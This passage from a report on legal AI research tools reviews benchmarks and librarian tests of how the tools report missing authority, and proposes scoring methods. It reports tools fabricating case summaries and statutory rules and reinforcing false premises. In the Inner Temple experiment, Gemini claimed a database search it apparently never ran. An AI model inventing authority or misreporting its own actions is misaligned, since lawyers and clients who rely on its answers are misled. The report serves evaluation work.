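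At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each response without knowing who or what had written it. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and clarity and presentation 10%. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the legal AI products scored between 78% and 81%, ChatGPT scored 80%, and the lawyers scored 71%, according to LawNext. The legal AI products did better on sources, averaging 76% compared with ChatGPT's 70%.

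ChatGPT searched the web by default, so its result is not comparable with that of GPT-4 in the Stanford study. The lawyers' average score was lower than that of the AI products, but they seem to have been better at avoiding complete failures. They received fewer zeros for accuracy, the score for a wrong or missing response, and often lost marks because a short, correct answer left out part of the model answer.

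The study treated most non-answers as failures, and its grading guide gives both missing and wrong responses zero for accuracy. This is scoring with λ = 0, which rewards guessing. Because of technical faults, Counsel Stack returned nothing on four questions and Midpage on three. In another 18 cases, the product replied that it could not find the right documents (eight from Midpage, eight from ChatGPT and two from Alexi).

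Some of those 18 responses earned partial credit, but not under any consistent rule. ChatGPT often reported that it could not find a particular judgment or law and then answered from memory. On a question about limits on political donations, it referred the user to the Federal Election Commission's website instead of trying to answer. The graders still gave that response half a point on average, "for unknown reasons" according to Vals AI.

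Every question had a model answer with sources, so none of the 18 reports could be fully satisfactory. The grading guide would also work poorly for a question with no authority, because a response without citations scores zero for sources. Even a perfect report of absence could earn at most 60% unless it cited the nearest authorities.

One question did require the products to determine both which states had a law and which did not. It asked how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application form for financial assistance. The answer was three (Colorado, Maryland and New York). The legal products found some of these laws or none, and no product mentioned Colorado, whose law was changing on July 1, just as the testing began. A tool that reports no such law in any state is wrong about three states and right about the other 47, although the score does not show this.

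The most relevant result came from one of two questions that named the wrong jurisdiction by mistake. Vals AI noticed the error too late to run the question again. Three of the four AI products, and the lawyers, had recognised the error and answered under the correct law. Vals AI left the question out of the scores because the false premise was accidental. One question is very little evidence, but it suggests that a future edition could include false premises on purpose.

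LawNext reports that the largest vendors, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, did not opt in to the Vals AI benchmark and gave no reason. The research company vLex agreed to enter its tool, Vincent AI, but withdrew before publication, saying that the benchmark was not designed for enterprise tools. Vals AI lets any vendor withdraw before it publishes the results, so products that did badly may be less likely to appear. It also discloses that at least one participating vendor is its customer.

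### Fifty-state surveys and provisions that do not exist

A tool that surveys the law of every state often has to report absence, because many states will not have the provision in question. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance. They compared the survey features of Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI with STARA, a research system built at Stanford. Some of the researchers had helped to build STARA, and one was an author of the 2024 study. The answer key came from an annual report that takes a team of attorneys at the US Department of Labor more than six months to compile.

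STARA splits each state's code into provisions and adds context, such as definitions and cross-references. A keyword filter then narrows the set, and a language model classifies the remaining provisions as relevant or not. The vendors publish little about how their survey features work.

The paper does not report how many questions had "no" as the correct answer. A baseline that always answered "yes" had a precision of 50%, which implies that half of them did. Westlaw AI's results imply about 60%. The last two columns below show figures for both possibilities, calculated using the original answer key.

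| Tool | Accuracy | Existing provisions found | Wrong "yes" answers | Share of "no" questions answered "yes" | "No" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 91% | 596 | 60–72% | 75–87% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 29% | 97 | 10–12% | 55–66% |
| STARA | 83% | 87% | 181 | 18–22% | 86–90% |

Of the two commercial tools, Westlaw AI usually reported a provision when the state had none. Lexis+ AI seldom did that, but it missed 71% of the provisions that existed. Since 50% to 60% of the correct answers were "no", a "no" from Lexis+ AI was only slightly more reliable than a guess.

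Both problems appeared on a question about food assistance. Some states can recover overpaid food assistance from a person's unemployment benefits. Alaska has no statute allowing this, but Westlaw AI answered that it does and cited four provisions. These covered the related subjects of child support, arrangements with other states, overpaid unemployment benefits, and collection within the food programme, but none gave the state this power.

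Lexis+ AI correctly left Alaska off its list of states. It also left off Alabama, which does have such a statute, so a lawyer could not have told from the list which omission was correct. STARA cited Alabama's statute and reported that it found no authority in Alaska.

Westlaw AI sometimes cited statutes for rules they do not contain, which goes further than stretching a related provision. When asked whether Tennessee employers can make voluntary payments to lower their unemployment tax rate, it described a 120-day deadline and a rule against refunds. The statute it cited contains neither and does not mention voluntary payments.

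How a user asks a question can also change which laws appear to be missing. Lexis+ AI can survey every state at once or up to three that the user selects. Afane and colleagues asked it 24 of the questions both ways, and 12 of the answers changed. Accuracy rose from 66% in the full survey to 83% with three states at a time. A lawyer interested in one state should therefore ask about that state separately before concluding from a 50-state list that it has no such law.

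The comparison was somewhat uneven because Westlaw AI accepted only 300 characters per question, against 5,000 for Lexis+ AI, so the researchers had to cut definitions that the other tools received. In one of the paper's two examples of shortened prompts, Westlaw AI's question differs from the one given to the other tools, though this may just be an error in the appendix. The questions allowed only true or false answers, so a tool could not report that it was unsure.

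### Errors in the official answer key

Afane and colleagues checked STARA's 181 apparent false positives against the statutes and found that 135 were correct, and that the Labor Department's attorneys had missed those provisions. Another 44 were reasoning errors, many involving old rules that no longer apply but remain in the code. In the last two, STARA had cited a different state's law.

Many of the omissions concerned whether a state can waive repayment when it has paid someone too much. The official report listed financial hardship as California's only ground for a waiver, but the state's statute also allows a waiver when recovery would be against "equity and good conscience", or when the employer induced the overpayment. In Michigan, the attorneys had missed nine provisions across 31 questions. Afane and colleagues suggest that states use different terms for the same idea, and that relevant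 text can appear in definitions or cross-references, where a person compiling a table may overlook it.

Each "no" in the official report is in effect a report of absence by experts. If 50% to 60% of the 1,647 answers were "no", the 135 omissions mean that roughly 14% to 16% of the "no" answers were false. The true share could be higher, because the researchers did not recheck provisions that both STARA and the attorneys had marked as absent. Anyone who builds an answer key for this kind of test should check the negative entries at least as carefully as the positive ones.

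The corrections raise STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%, but that figure is not comparable with those for the commercial tools, because the researchers checked all of STARA's disagreements with the key and only a sample of the commercial tools' disagreements. In the sample, about 10% of Westlaw AI's apparent false positives were correct, compared with three of eight for Lexis+ AI. Even if Westlaw AI had found all 135 of the missing provisions, its accuracy would rise by only about eight percentage points, to 66%. Lexis+ AI's score could fall, since any of those provisions that it had also missed would now count as errors.

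STARA falsely reported absence too. It missed 69 provisions in the original key, 24 of them on two questions. Its keyword filter had probably discarded statutes with unusual wording before the language model could read them. It also searched only statutes, so it missed rules on part-time work that Utah, Oregon and Nevada had adopted through regulations or official policy.

### Information missing from a contract

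An absence is much easier to check in a single document than in a whole country's law, because a person can read the document to the end. Anna Guo and Arthur Souza Rodrigues tested the single-document case in *Putting AI to the Test in Real-World Legal Work* (2025), an evaluation for in-house lawyers. They compared two specialist legal products, GC AI and Vecflow's Oliver, with ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Google's NotebookLM and DeepSeek-V3.

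According to LLRX, when information was missing from a document, such as a redacted liability cap, the tools made up an answer instead of indicating that they could not answer. When a leading question assumed an obligation that the document did not contain, most tools reinforced the mistake, and only specialist tools correctly identified that the obligation was absent.

The tools did not have to search a large collection, so an incomplete search probably does not explain these failures. They suggest that better retrieval alone would not make tools report absence reliably. But LLRX gives no error rates, and the products date from 2024.

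LLRX also cites a 2025 study by Bakht Munir and colleagues, *Evaluating AI in Legal Operations*, which tested five products, including Lexis+ AI, and found that false premises multiply hallucinations. This seems to conflict with the Stanford results, in which Lexis+ AI handled 16 of 22 false premises correctly. The difference may be because many of the Stanford premises were absurd, which makes them easier for a tool to detect than plausible mistakes.

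### A trial with law students

The studies so far grade a tool's answers, but a lawyer can correct those answers before using them. Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues tested people using the tools in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), a randomised trial with 127 law students. The students did some tasks with Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources, some with OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length but had no legal database, and some without AI.

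LLRX reports that students using Vincent AI produced about as many hallucinations as students working without AI. Those using o1-preview produced better analysis but introduced more hallucinations. Both tools made the students much more productive.

This is encouraging for retrieval, because errors in finished work are closer to what a court or client would see. However, people may not catch false reports of absence as readily, because discovering a missed case takes a new search. An experiment could measure this by giving some participants a tool that omits the controlling decision and counting how many find it anyway.

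### Products these studies did not test

None of these studies tested Westlaw's Deep Research, which Thomson Reuters released after the Vals study had collected its answers. None tested CoCounsel, the product involved in *Farris*, on legal research either. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that an earlier Vals report included CoCounsel and Vincent AI, but that report covered tasks such as summarising documents, not legal research. The earlier report also included Harvey, a widely used legal assistant that moved into legal research only after an agreement with LexisNexis in June 2025.

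Afane and colleagues tested the 50-state surveys produced by Protégé, LexisNexis' current assistant, in one area of law. They did not test its answers to ordinary research questions. The Stanford figures for Lexis+ AI predate Protégé and should not be used to judge it. The only result here for Vincent AI comes from the student trial, which measured the students' work rather than the tool's answers on their own.

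Restricted access is one reason such tests are difficult. LexisNexis' terms prohibit automated queries, and Magesh and colleagues had to paste each question into the commercial tools by hand. They released half of their questions, with the tools' answers and the grades, and kept a random half private so that later models could not train on it. Other researchers could regrade the released answers to count false reports of absence, and the private half could still provide a fresh test of the current products.

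## What law librarians have found

Law librarians choose research tools for firms, courts and universities, and train the people who use them. Some also test the tools. Mart's comparison of six databases and Hellyer's citator study both came from law libraries. Filevine's product manager was still citing Hellyer's study in 2026 when presenting a rival citator, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026).

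Librarians can often try products that outside researchers struggle to get. As of March 2026, LexisNexis offered its new 50-state survey feature only to faculty, and UNC Law Library had published a test of it by late April. Magesh and colleagues, by contrast, got Westlaw's AI tool only after releasing the first version of their study. But access varies among librarians too. LLRX's *Evaluating Generative AI for Legal Research*, several librarians' 2024 plan for shared tests, notes that most academic law librarians could use Lexis+ AI, while Westlaw had not yet released its research product to universities.

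### Three questions for three products

In February 2025, law firm librarians Mark Gediman, Cindy Guyer and Tanya Livshits told the Southern California Association of Law Libraries how they had compared Lexis+ AI, Westlaw Precision AI and vLex's Vincent AI. They judged the answers on accuracy, depth, primary sources, secondary sources, format and the options for refining an answer. The legal technology blog LawSites described the session from a recording, a transcript and the slides.

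The first question was about an interlocutory appeal, which a party brings before the case ends. The second was about a 2024 California law that gives employees leave after a reproductive loss, such as a miscarriage. The third was about class certification, a court's permission for one person to sue on behalf of a group.

| Question | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw Precision AI | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|---|
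| Time limit for certifying an interlocutory appeal in the Ninth Circuit | Correct, with the statute and cases | Correct, with nearly the same authorities | Correct, but the list of authorities omitted the key statute |
| Whether employees can sue under the leave law | Found no explicit right to sue | Found no explicit right to sue | Found a right to sue, and a regulation the others missed |
| Standard for appealing a class certification decision in California | Correct, but repetitive and without the warning to appeal a denial immediately | Correct, with the warning in a confusing list and many irrelevant secondary sources | Correct, with a clear warning and some irrelevant secondary sources |

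The second question came closest to lacking controlling authority. The law was about a year old, and LawSites mentions no court decision on the point. But the legislature placed the leave in section 12945.6 of the Government Code, part of California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. That Act lets employees sue over unlawful employment practices once the state issues a right-to-sue notice. "No explicit right to sue" may therefore be true of the leave section and still mislead an employee. Vincent's conclusion looks better, although Gediman thought it rested on "an arguable assumption" about the statute's wording.

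Gediman did not declare a winner. This was the only question on which any of the tools reported an absence, so the comparison does not show whether those reports were correct.

The first question may also contain a gap. As LawSites words it, the question is how long a party has to seek certification from the district court. The accepted answer was ten days after the certification order, which cannot be the deadline for requesting that order. Ten days is the time for asking the court of appeals to hear the case. A complete answer would have given that limit and explained that the federal statute, 28 U.S.C. § 1292(b), sets no deadline for the earlier request to the district court.

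On the third question, Guyer considered the missing warning "kind of important". Under California's "death knell" doctrine, a party must appeal a denial of class certification immediately. A lawyer who read only the Lexis+ AI answer might wait until the case ended and lose the right to appeal. Every sentence in such an answer can be true, but leaving out the exception has much the same effect as falsely reporting that no exception exists. One advantage of having experienced researchers judge the answers is that they know the subject well enough to notice such omissions.

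The sample is far too small to rank the products. A tool that is right only half the time has a one-in-eight chance of answering three questions correctly. The librarians also knew which product each answer came from, unlike the graders in the Vals study, and only one librarian seems to have handled each question. A preference for a certain layout could easily have affected the scores.

Gediman also warned that the same system gives a slightly different answer each time. Suppose two identical tools each answer "no right to sue" in seven runs out of ten. If a librarian runs each tool once, the two answers will differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). To show that the products really differed on the leave law, the librarians would have had to ask each one several times.

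### The benchmarking panel

Guyer discussed the comparison again in July 2025, on a panel at the American Association of Law Libraries (AALL) annual conference in Portland, Oregon. The other speakers were Sean Harrington of the University of Oklahoma and Nick Hafen of Brigham Young University. In its report on the session, LawSites this time called the Lexis product in the comparison Protégé instead of Lexis+ AI. LexisNexis had introduced Protégé only a month before the February meeting, so it is unclear which product the results describe.

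Hafen explained why lawyers find it hard to grade answers: "We are always arguing about what the correct answer is." In the dispute over the leave law, for example, a grader who accepts only "yes" or "no" would have to settle the law first, and would then mark down a tool that accurately described the uncertainty.

Harrington added that vendors do not let testers examine their systems from the inside. Early products sent questions to a single model, GPT-4, but most now use mixtures of models. A tester who gets different answers in March and June therefore can't tell whether the vendor changed a model or the search, or whether the answer varied by chance. The 2024 plan for shared tests describes a similar problem with the corpus. Some databases list their coverage as "selected cases before 1980" without explaining the selection, and even a full list may not show which materials the AI can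 reach.

The panelists were wary of vendors' studies of their own tools, such as Harvey's, which reported 74% "human-level" output, and Paxton AI's, which reported 94.7% accuracy. They considered an earlier Vals AI study the most rigorous because it used tasks from law firms and compared the tools with human lawyers.

The panel recommended that firms running their own tests start with simple comparisons for a specific use, involve the people who will use the tool, and treat every result as a snapshot. It also recommended realistic prompts, such as a first-year associate might write, over polished "gold standard" questions. Realistic prompts are a good way to test how a tool reports the absence of authority, because real users often assume that the authority they want exists. Schwartz asked ChatGPT to "argue that" bankruptcy paused the deadline, and a neutrally worded test question might have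 missed the danger.

A test built from realistic prompts may still lack questions with no answer. A firm that collects last month's questions may find that nearly all of them have controlling authority, and it would then have to add unsettled questions deliberately.

The panel also wanted vendors to disclose more and suggested an industry standard similar to SOC 2, an audit report on how a company protects customer data. Harrington expected only the largest law firms to have enough bargaining power to get this.

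### An invented case and eight chatbots

In *You're right to be skeptical!*, McLaren and Rowe (2025) tested general chatbots with a citation to a nonexistent case. In *Hallucinated case citations*, an article in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, librarians describe the real enquiry that led them to try this. They were used to mangled citations, with the wrong year or a misspelled name, and could usually work out which case the reader wanted. This time they tried every tool they had before concluding that the case did not exist. Correcting possible typing errors first is a sensible way to tell an invented citation from a mangled one.

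Inner Temple Library's *Question-and-response experiment* (2025) gives the chatbots' full answers. The librarians asked eight services for a summary of *Johnson v Smith & Co* [2015] EWCA Civ 1230, supposedly a decision of the Court of Appeal in England and Wales. Six of the services invented one. Four of the six summaries were about undisclosed commissions on car loans, the subject of a real 2024 decision, *Johnson v FirstRand Bank*. In Meta AI's summary, which was about a dishonest solicitor, the court applied a Supreme Court decision from 2016, the year after the supposed judgment.

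The other two responses were better. The paid version of ChatGPT reported an absence, replying that it could not locate the case and that the citation might contain an error. Claude replied that it had no database of cases and might invent details, which is closer to a refusal.

When the librarians asked the six whether the case was made up, five replied that it was or appeared to be. Perplexity replied that the case was real but that its own summary had been wrong. The free version of Gemini replied that it had "searched legal databases and resources" and found no record, although its previous answer had said it could not access legal documents. Its conclusion was correct, but it had probably never run the search it cited.

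The five corrections are weak evidence that the chatbots could recognise a fake, because the question suggested the answer. The librarians did not ask the same question about a real case, so a chatbot that agreed with every suggestion would have done just as well. The versions tested are also nearly two years old. Still, the experiment shows why a lawyer should not verify a case by asking the chatbot that supplied it, which is what Schwartz did with *Varghese*.

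### Tests and guidance from 2026

The most useful 2026 test for this subject is UNC Law Library's comparison of 50-state surveys, in which Protégé found no statutes or regulations for most states. The librarian noticed that the tools' alternative search terms varied between entries in the same survey. Westlaw's output for Minnesota included an explicit assumption that the user wanted law on conduct relevant to the claim. If one state's entry is empty and its neighbour's is full, the tool may have run different searches, so a reader can't safely conclude that the states' laws differ. The comparison used one prompt on one subject, but Afane and colleagues found similar inconsistency across a much larger set of questions.

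In June 2026, a UNC librarian described how Lexis and Westlaw label opinions that discuss invented cases. Lexis was introducing a new warning, marked with a pink triangle, but had not yet made its text searchable. A researcher who searched for the new wording at the time would have found nothing, although opinions carrying it were already in the database. The librarian had learned of a change in Westlaw's wording only because a saved search for the old wording stopped working.

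Much of this information came from contacts at the vendors. These contacts help librarians learn how a product works, but they also make librarians less independent, because librarians rely on the same people for early access and explanations. Librarians can have other ties too. Rebecca Fordon, a co-founder of the blog AI Law Librarians, was a 2024 member of the vLex Fastcase 50, an honour named after a vendor, according to her AALL biography. She also serves on the board of the Free Law Project, a nonprofit that works to widen public access to legal materials. Neither shows bias, but librarians who publish tests should disclose such ties.

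AALL's own guidance in 2026 was a guide for nonlawyers, which it announced on June 23, according to Virginia Courts' *Best Practices for Using AI in Legal Research*. Amy Small, the director of the Texas State Law Library, wrote it with three colleagues. The guide covers when AI is appropriate, how to write prompts and how to verify the results, according to Texas State Law Library's *Best Practices for Using AI in Legal Research* (2026). The audience makes sense because people without lawyers account for most of the American entries in Charlotin's database.

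A research review by AI Law Librarians, republished on LLRX, similarly advises lawyers to word questions neutrally and check answers more carefully when the subject is local law. One study it cites put the same legal scenarios to general chatbots and found hallucination rates of 45% for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney.

According to the review, a 2025 study usually tests 2024 products. In LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), Charlotin called the Stanford study "old and outdated" and people who use it against vendors in 2026 "foolish and cringe". LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) makes the same point more gently, noting that the study does not cover Protégé. Librarians have also presented the old results as current. UNC Law Library's June 2026 post says that tools of this type hallucinate "at rates of 17%-33%", which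 are the Stanford figures from spring 2024.

Charlotin is surely right that the old rates do not describe current products. Charlotin also writes that the tools are now much better, which is plausible given how much the underlying models have improved, but the article contains no new measurements. The Southern California comparison is almost two years old, so the same caution applies to it.

Casetext, which developed CoCounsel before Thomson Reuters bought the company, used to advertise that the product would answer from reliable sources or not "answer at all". Charlotin found that Thomson Reuters, in its later marketing, promised only to reduce hallucinations and told users to verify everything. A lawyer who relied on the old promise might have taken any answer from CoCounsel as proof that authority existed.

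### Deciding that a search is finished

Law schools were teaching students how to handle empty searches long before language models existed. The University of Illinois' legal research course, *Law 627*, teaches students to distinguish "there is no answer" from "I can't find one". Students should ask whether they have followed every lead from secondary sources, updated the authorities they used and completed their research plan. They can also stop when every search returns the same material.

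The University of San Francisco's *Developing a Research Strategy* recommends rethinking the approach after 30 to 45 minutes without results. The researcher might try a broader rule, similar facts or another state's law. The guide also recommends using more than one publisher, because Lexis and Westlaw hold many of the same cases but differ in their treatises and practice guides.

*Zero Is an Answer* (2013), a column in Slaw, recommends estimating how likely the source is to exist, a step that many checklists omit. An empty result deserves more suspicion if the person who asked is certain that the source exists than if they said, "I don't think X exists, but check anyway." This estimate is the starting chance *p* in the formula for empty searches. The column also suggests asking an expert. In British Columbia, a researcher could once ask the Registrar of Regulations whether a regulation existed,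 and the Registrar's answer was better evidence than another database search.

These rules have a weakness when no authority turns up. "Every search returns the same cases" is a useful signal when there are cases to return, but ten empty searches may only repeat the same mistake. One question on the Illinois checklist is whether the student has found all the mandatory authorities, which someone with an empty result cannot know. Blair and Maron's experiment showed that a researcher's confidence is not enough either.

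### What to record when nothing turns up

Because confidence is unreliable, librarians teach researchers to leave a record that someone else can check. The San Francisco guide tells students who find little or no authority to list the sources they searched and the queries they used, so that a supervisor can judge whether the strategy was sound. SlawTips' *Document, Document, Document* recommends a memo listing each database and the exact search language, even for a short task. AALL's *Principles & Standards for Legal Research Competency* also includes documenting research strategies.

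For the Raleigh question before the Fourth Circuit ruled, part of such a record might look like this:

| Source | What the researcher did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Employment law treatise | Checked the index under "notice" and "writing" | Cites the Sixth and Ninth Circuit decisions |
| Citator | Read all 150 decisions citing the Act for its notice requirement | No controlling decision on text messages |
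| Second case database | Searched for "text message" or "SMS" with the Act's name | The same two decisions |
| Federal agency that enforces the Act | Telephoned to ask about regulations | None on the form of notice |

A supervisor could see within a minute that the researcher had not looked at how the Fourth Circuit reads "written" in other statutes. If the researcher had reported only "I found nothing," the supervisor would not have known about this gap.

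AI products now keep some of this record automatically. Thomson Reuters (2026) describes Deep Research as showing its work "in real time, step by step", and its log could be more complete than a tired associate's notes. To serve the same purpose as the memo, the log must also include the exact search terms, the searches that returned nothing and the collections the tool did not search. The search software itself should produce this log. Gemini's account of its database search suggests that a language model's polished explanation of its reasoning or searches is no substitute.

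According to LawNext, Clearbrief's audit trail covers the legal and factual citations in a document, so a partner can see that someone checked them. A lawyer who tells a court that no decision exists would still need a separate record of the search, including any steps taken outside the software, such as the call to the agency.

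## How to measure reports of absence

A supervisor can use a search memo to judge a single report of absence. To judge a tool, a tester needs many questions for which lawyers already know whether controlling authority exists, and a scoring method that counts each type of error separately.

### The response table

Before the test, lawyers sort the questions by the state of the law. A question is settled if controlling authority answers it, conflicting if controlling authorities disagree, and undecided if no controlling authority answers it. A fourth group contains questions with a false premise. After the test, graders sort the responses. The table shows invented results for a tool called A.

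| True state of the law | Correct authority | Wrong authority | Report of absence | Refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 640 | 50 | 80 | 30 | 800 |
| Conflicting | – | 20 | 35 | 5 | 60 |
| Undecided | – | 15 | 80 | 5 | 100 |
| False premise | – | 4 | 35 | 1 | 40 |

"Wrong authority" covers fabricated citations, overruled cases and decisions from other courts presented as controlling. A response that cites both sides of a conflict is a report of absence, and so is one that corrects a false premise. The 200 questions in the lower three rows all lack the authority that the user asked for. Four rates follow from the table:

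| Rate | Definition | Tool A |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Reports of absence on questions that lack authority, divided by all such questions | 150 / 200 = 75% |
| False report rate | Reports of absence on settled questions, divided by all settled questions | 80 / 800 = 10% |
| Share of reports that are right | Correct reports of absence, divided by all reports of absence | 150 / 230 = 65% |
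| Refusal rate | Refusals, divided by all questions | 41 / 1,000 = 4% |

Graders should also give separate labels to different kinds of negative answer, such as "this search found nothing" and "no such case exists."

That distinction can change a study's conclusions, as Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) found in *DeclineCraft*, a test built from the documentation of the video game *Minecraft*. One question concerned copper horse armor, an item newer than the documents the models could search. One model correctly replied that the documents did not contain the answer. Another replied that copper horse armor "is not a recognized item in the game", a claim it had no basis for. When the researchers gave no credit for such denials, turning on step-by-step reasoning made 8 of 13 models worse at abstaining on questions they could not answer, at least when they had no documents to search. That finding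 changed when the researchers counted the denials as abstentions.

The "correct authority" column also combines right answers with right sources. In *Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (2026), between 33% and 63% of responses to civil-law questions, depending on the model, gave the right answer without citing the authority in the answer key. In criminal law, 15% to 22% of responses cited the right authority but gave the wrong answer. Tool A's 640 should include only responses that got both right.

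### What one accuracy figure hides

Tool A answered 640 settled questions correctly and reported absence on 150 of the 200 questions that lack authority, so its accuracy is 79%. Tool B would have the same accuracy if it answered 760 settled questions correctly but reported absence on only 30 of the 200 that lack authority.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79% | 79% |
| Detection rate | 75% | 15% |
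| False report rate | 10% | 1% |
| Responses with wrong authority | 89 | 189 |

A lawyer who uses tool B will seldom get a false report that authority is missing, but will get more than twice as many bad citations. The two commercial survey tools that Afane and colleagues tested also had similar accuracy but opposite kinds of error.

A single combined score can rise while a tool gets worse at recognising absence. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on general-knowledge questions, half of them unanswerable. Giving the models a search tool raised their average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the share of correct abstentions on unanswerable questions from 54.7% to 47.7%. Averaging the two measures would show an improvement from about 55% to 58%.

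The F1 score, which combines recall and precision, does not count correct "no" answers when researchers calculate it for positive answers, as they usually do. In the results from Afane and colleagues, a baseline that answered "yes" to every question, and so never reported an absence, had an F1 of 0.67, higher than Westlaw AI (0.64) and Lexis+ AI (0.41).

### How often authority is missing

The detection and false report rates do not tell a lawyer how far to trust a particular report of absence. That also depends on how often the lawyer's questions lack authority. If this share is *π*, the detection rate is *D* and the false report rate is *F*, the share of reports that are right is

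πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

For tool A, with *D* = 75% and *F* = 10%, the results are:

| Share of questions that lack authority | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 88% |
| 20% | 65% |
| 5% | 28% |

The tool is the same in every row. In the last row, 50 of the 1,000 questions lack authority, and the tool detects 37 or 38 of them. It also falsely reports absence on 95 of the 950 settled questions, so most of its reports of absence are wrong.

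Published tests contain far more unanswerable questions than a law office is likely to see. Half of the questions used by Xie and colleagues are unanswerable, as are 30% in *DeclineCraft*. The share of reports of absence that are correct will therefore usually be higher in such tests than in everyday use. A firm can estimate its own *π* by checking a random sample of past research requests, then put it in the formula.

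When absences are rare, reducing false reports helps much more than detecting more absences. At *π* = 5%, perfect detection would raise the share of tool A's reports that are correct only from 28% to 34%. To reach 90% without improving detection, tool A would have to cut its false report rate from 10% to about 0.4%.

### Risk-coverage curves

When a tool answers only above a minimum confidence score, raising the minimum usually means fewer answers and fewer mistakes. Researchers describe this trade-off with two measures, which *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) defines for *N* questions with *C* correct answers and *E* errors:

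coverage = (C + E) / N

risk = E / (C + E)

Coverage is the share of questions answered, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. An invented tool might produce these results:

| Minimum confidence | Answered, out of 1,000 | Wrong | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 210 | 100% | 21% |
| 0.7 | 800 | 80 | 80% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 500 | 15 | 50% | 3% |

Plotting risk against coverage for every possible minimum gives the risk-coverage curve. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes the area under the curve as a popular summary, and a smaller area is better. But the area averages over settings that nobody would use, such as answering 2% of questions. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) therefore also reports the risk at 80% and 90% coverage, which is easier to apply.

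Risk should never appear without coverage, because a tool can lower its risk by answering only the easiest questions. One way to combine them is the utility score in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*:

U = ((1 − t)C − tE) / N = coverage × (1 − risk − t)

Here *t* is the confidence a tool should have before it answers, as in Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule. A tool that never answers scores 0. With *t* = 0.9, the three settings in the table score −0.11, 0 and 0.035, so the most cautious setting scores best.

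These measures were designed for systems that either answer or stay silent, and a report of absence is neither an answer nor silence. If a tester treats tool A's reports as silence, its coverage is 73% and its risk is 12%, but the results leave out the 80 false reports. If the tester treats them as claims that can be wrong, coverage rises to 96% and risk to 18%. The second method is better for legal research because a lawyer may act on a report of absence. With either method, a product that shows no confidence score has only one point on the graph.

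### Cost-weighted scores

A weighted score makes the tester state how bad each error is. Demir multiplied the number of wrong citations by *k* and added the number of unnecessary reviews by a person. In that formula a false "none" costs no more than a review, because a person then looks at the question. A lawyer who receives a false report of absence may not look again, so it needs its own weight, *m*:

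cost = k × wrong authority + m × false reports + refusals

If *k* and *m* are both 5, tool A's total penalty is 886 and tool B's is 998. If a false report is twice as bad as a wrong authority (*k* = 5, *m* = 10), tool A's penalty is 1,286 and tool B's is only 1,038. The second set of weights might suit a firm whose lawyers always read the cases a tool cites but rarely repeat its searches. A tester should publish results for several sets of weights, because the weights can change which tool does better.

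Taranukhin and Shwartz instead weight the claims in an answer by risk. Background statements are low risk, claims that affect planning are medium risk, and claims about matters such as deadlines, custody or immigration status are high risk. The score is the total weight of the unsupported claims divided by the total weight of all claims. Suppose an answer contains nine sound background claims, each with a weight of 1, and one false deadline with a weight of 5. Only 10% of its claims are wrong, but its weighted error is 5/14, or 36%. They propose fixing the weights before the test and checking afterward whether different weights change the conclusion.

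### Building questions that have no answer

Settled questions are easy to collect from old research memos. Questions without authority are harder to collect because someone has to establish that no authority exists, and each way of doing so has a weakness.

A tester who controls the corpus can remove the answer to a question from it. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) describes 400 questions treated this way for each of three datasets. On average, a system that combined several kinds of search refused 77% of them and gave unsupported wrong answers to 13%. The remaining 10% or so appear to be correct answers that the model gave despite the removal, which the paper calls "gold leak". Legal answers can also leak through other documents, because judges restate earlier holdings. Removing *Fishman* to test Schwartz's question would achieve little if *Ireland*, which explains *Fishman*, stayed in the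 corpus. The removed answer also still exists outside the corpus, so a system could correctly report that its search found no controlling decision, but not that no court has decided the question.

Testers can also use a corpus that ends before the deciding case. Thakur and colleagues froze the *Minecraft* documentation at March 31, 2025, and wrote 300 questions from pages created later and, by the same process, 700 answerable questions from the older pages. A legal tester could freeze a database on the day before the Fourth Circuit's ruling on text messages and ask the Raleigh question.

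The main danger is that the model learned the later decision in training. Thakur and colleagues checked for this by testing whether models could answer the questions correctly without any documents. They also dropped questions containing words such as "new" or "recently", which could reveal that the answer was missing. In law, a tester must also check that no earlier decision already answered the question, since courts often present a ruling as an application of older cases. The method is difficult to use on commercial products because a date filter may hide later decisions from the search, but it can't remove them from the model's training.

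Certified questions come with a dated statement from judges that they found no controlling precedent, as in the Fifth Circuit's order in *Stanford*. Once the state's highest court answers, the same question can serve as a settled one. But a court may certify a question despite some precedent, as in *Cuevas Machine*, so a lawyer still has to read the order. These questions can also be too easy, because once the order is in the database, a tool can find a document that states the absence outright. Most undecided questions have no such document, and Xie and colleagues found that this kind of negative evidence makes models much better at abstaining.

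A tester can use a documented circuit split to create a pair of questions that differ only in place. In the Shift Notice Act example, the text-message question was settled for a federal court in Ohio but undecided for one in Raleigh until the Fourth Circuit ruled. Magesh and colleagues used Bloomberg Law articles on current splits for their circuit-split questions, but asked only about circuits that had taken a side. To add the undecided half of each pair, a tester would need to research the remaining circuits, because a circuit missing from a published list may still have ruled.

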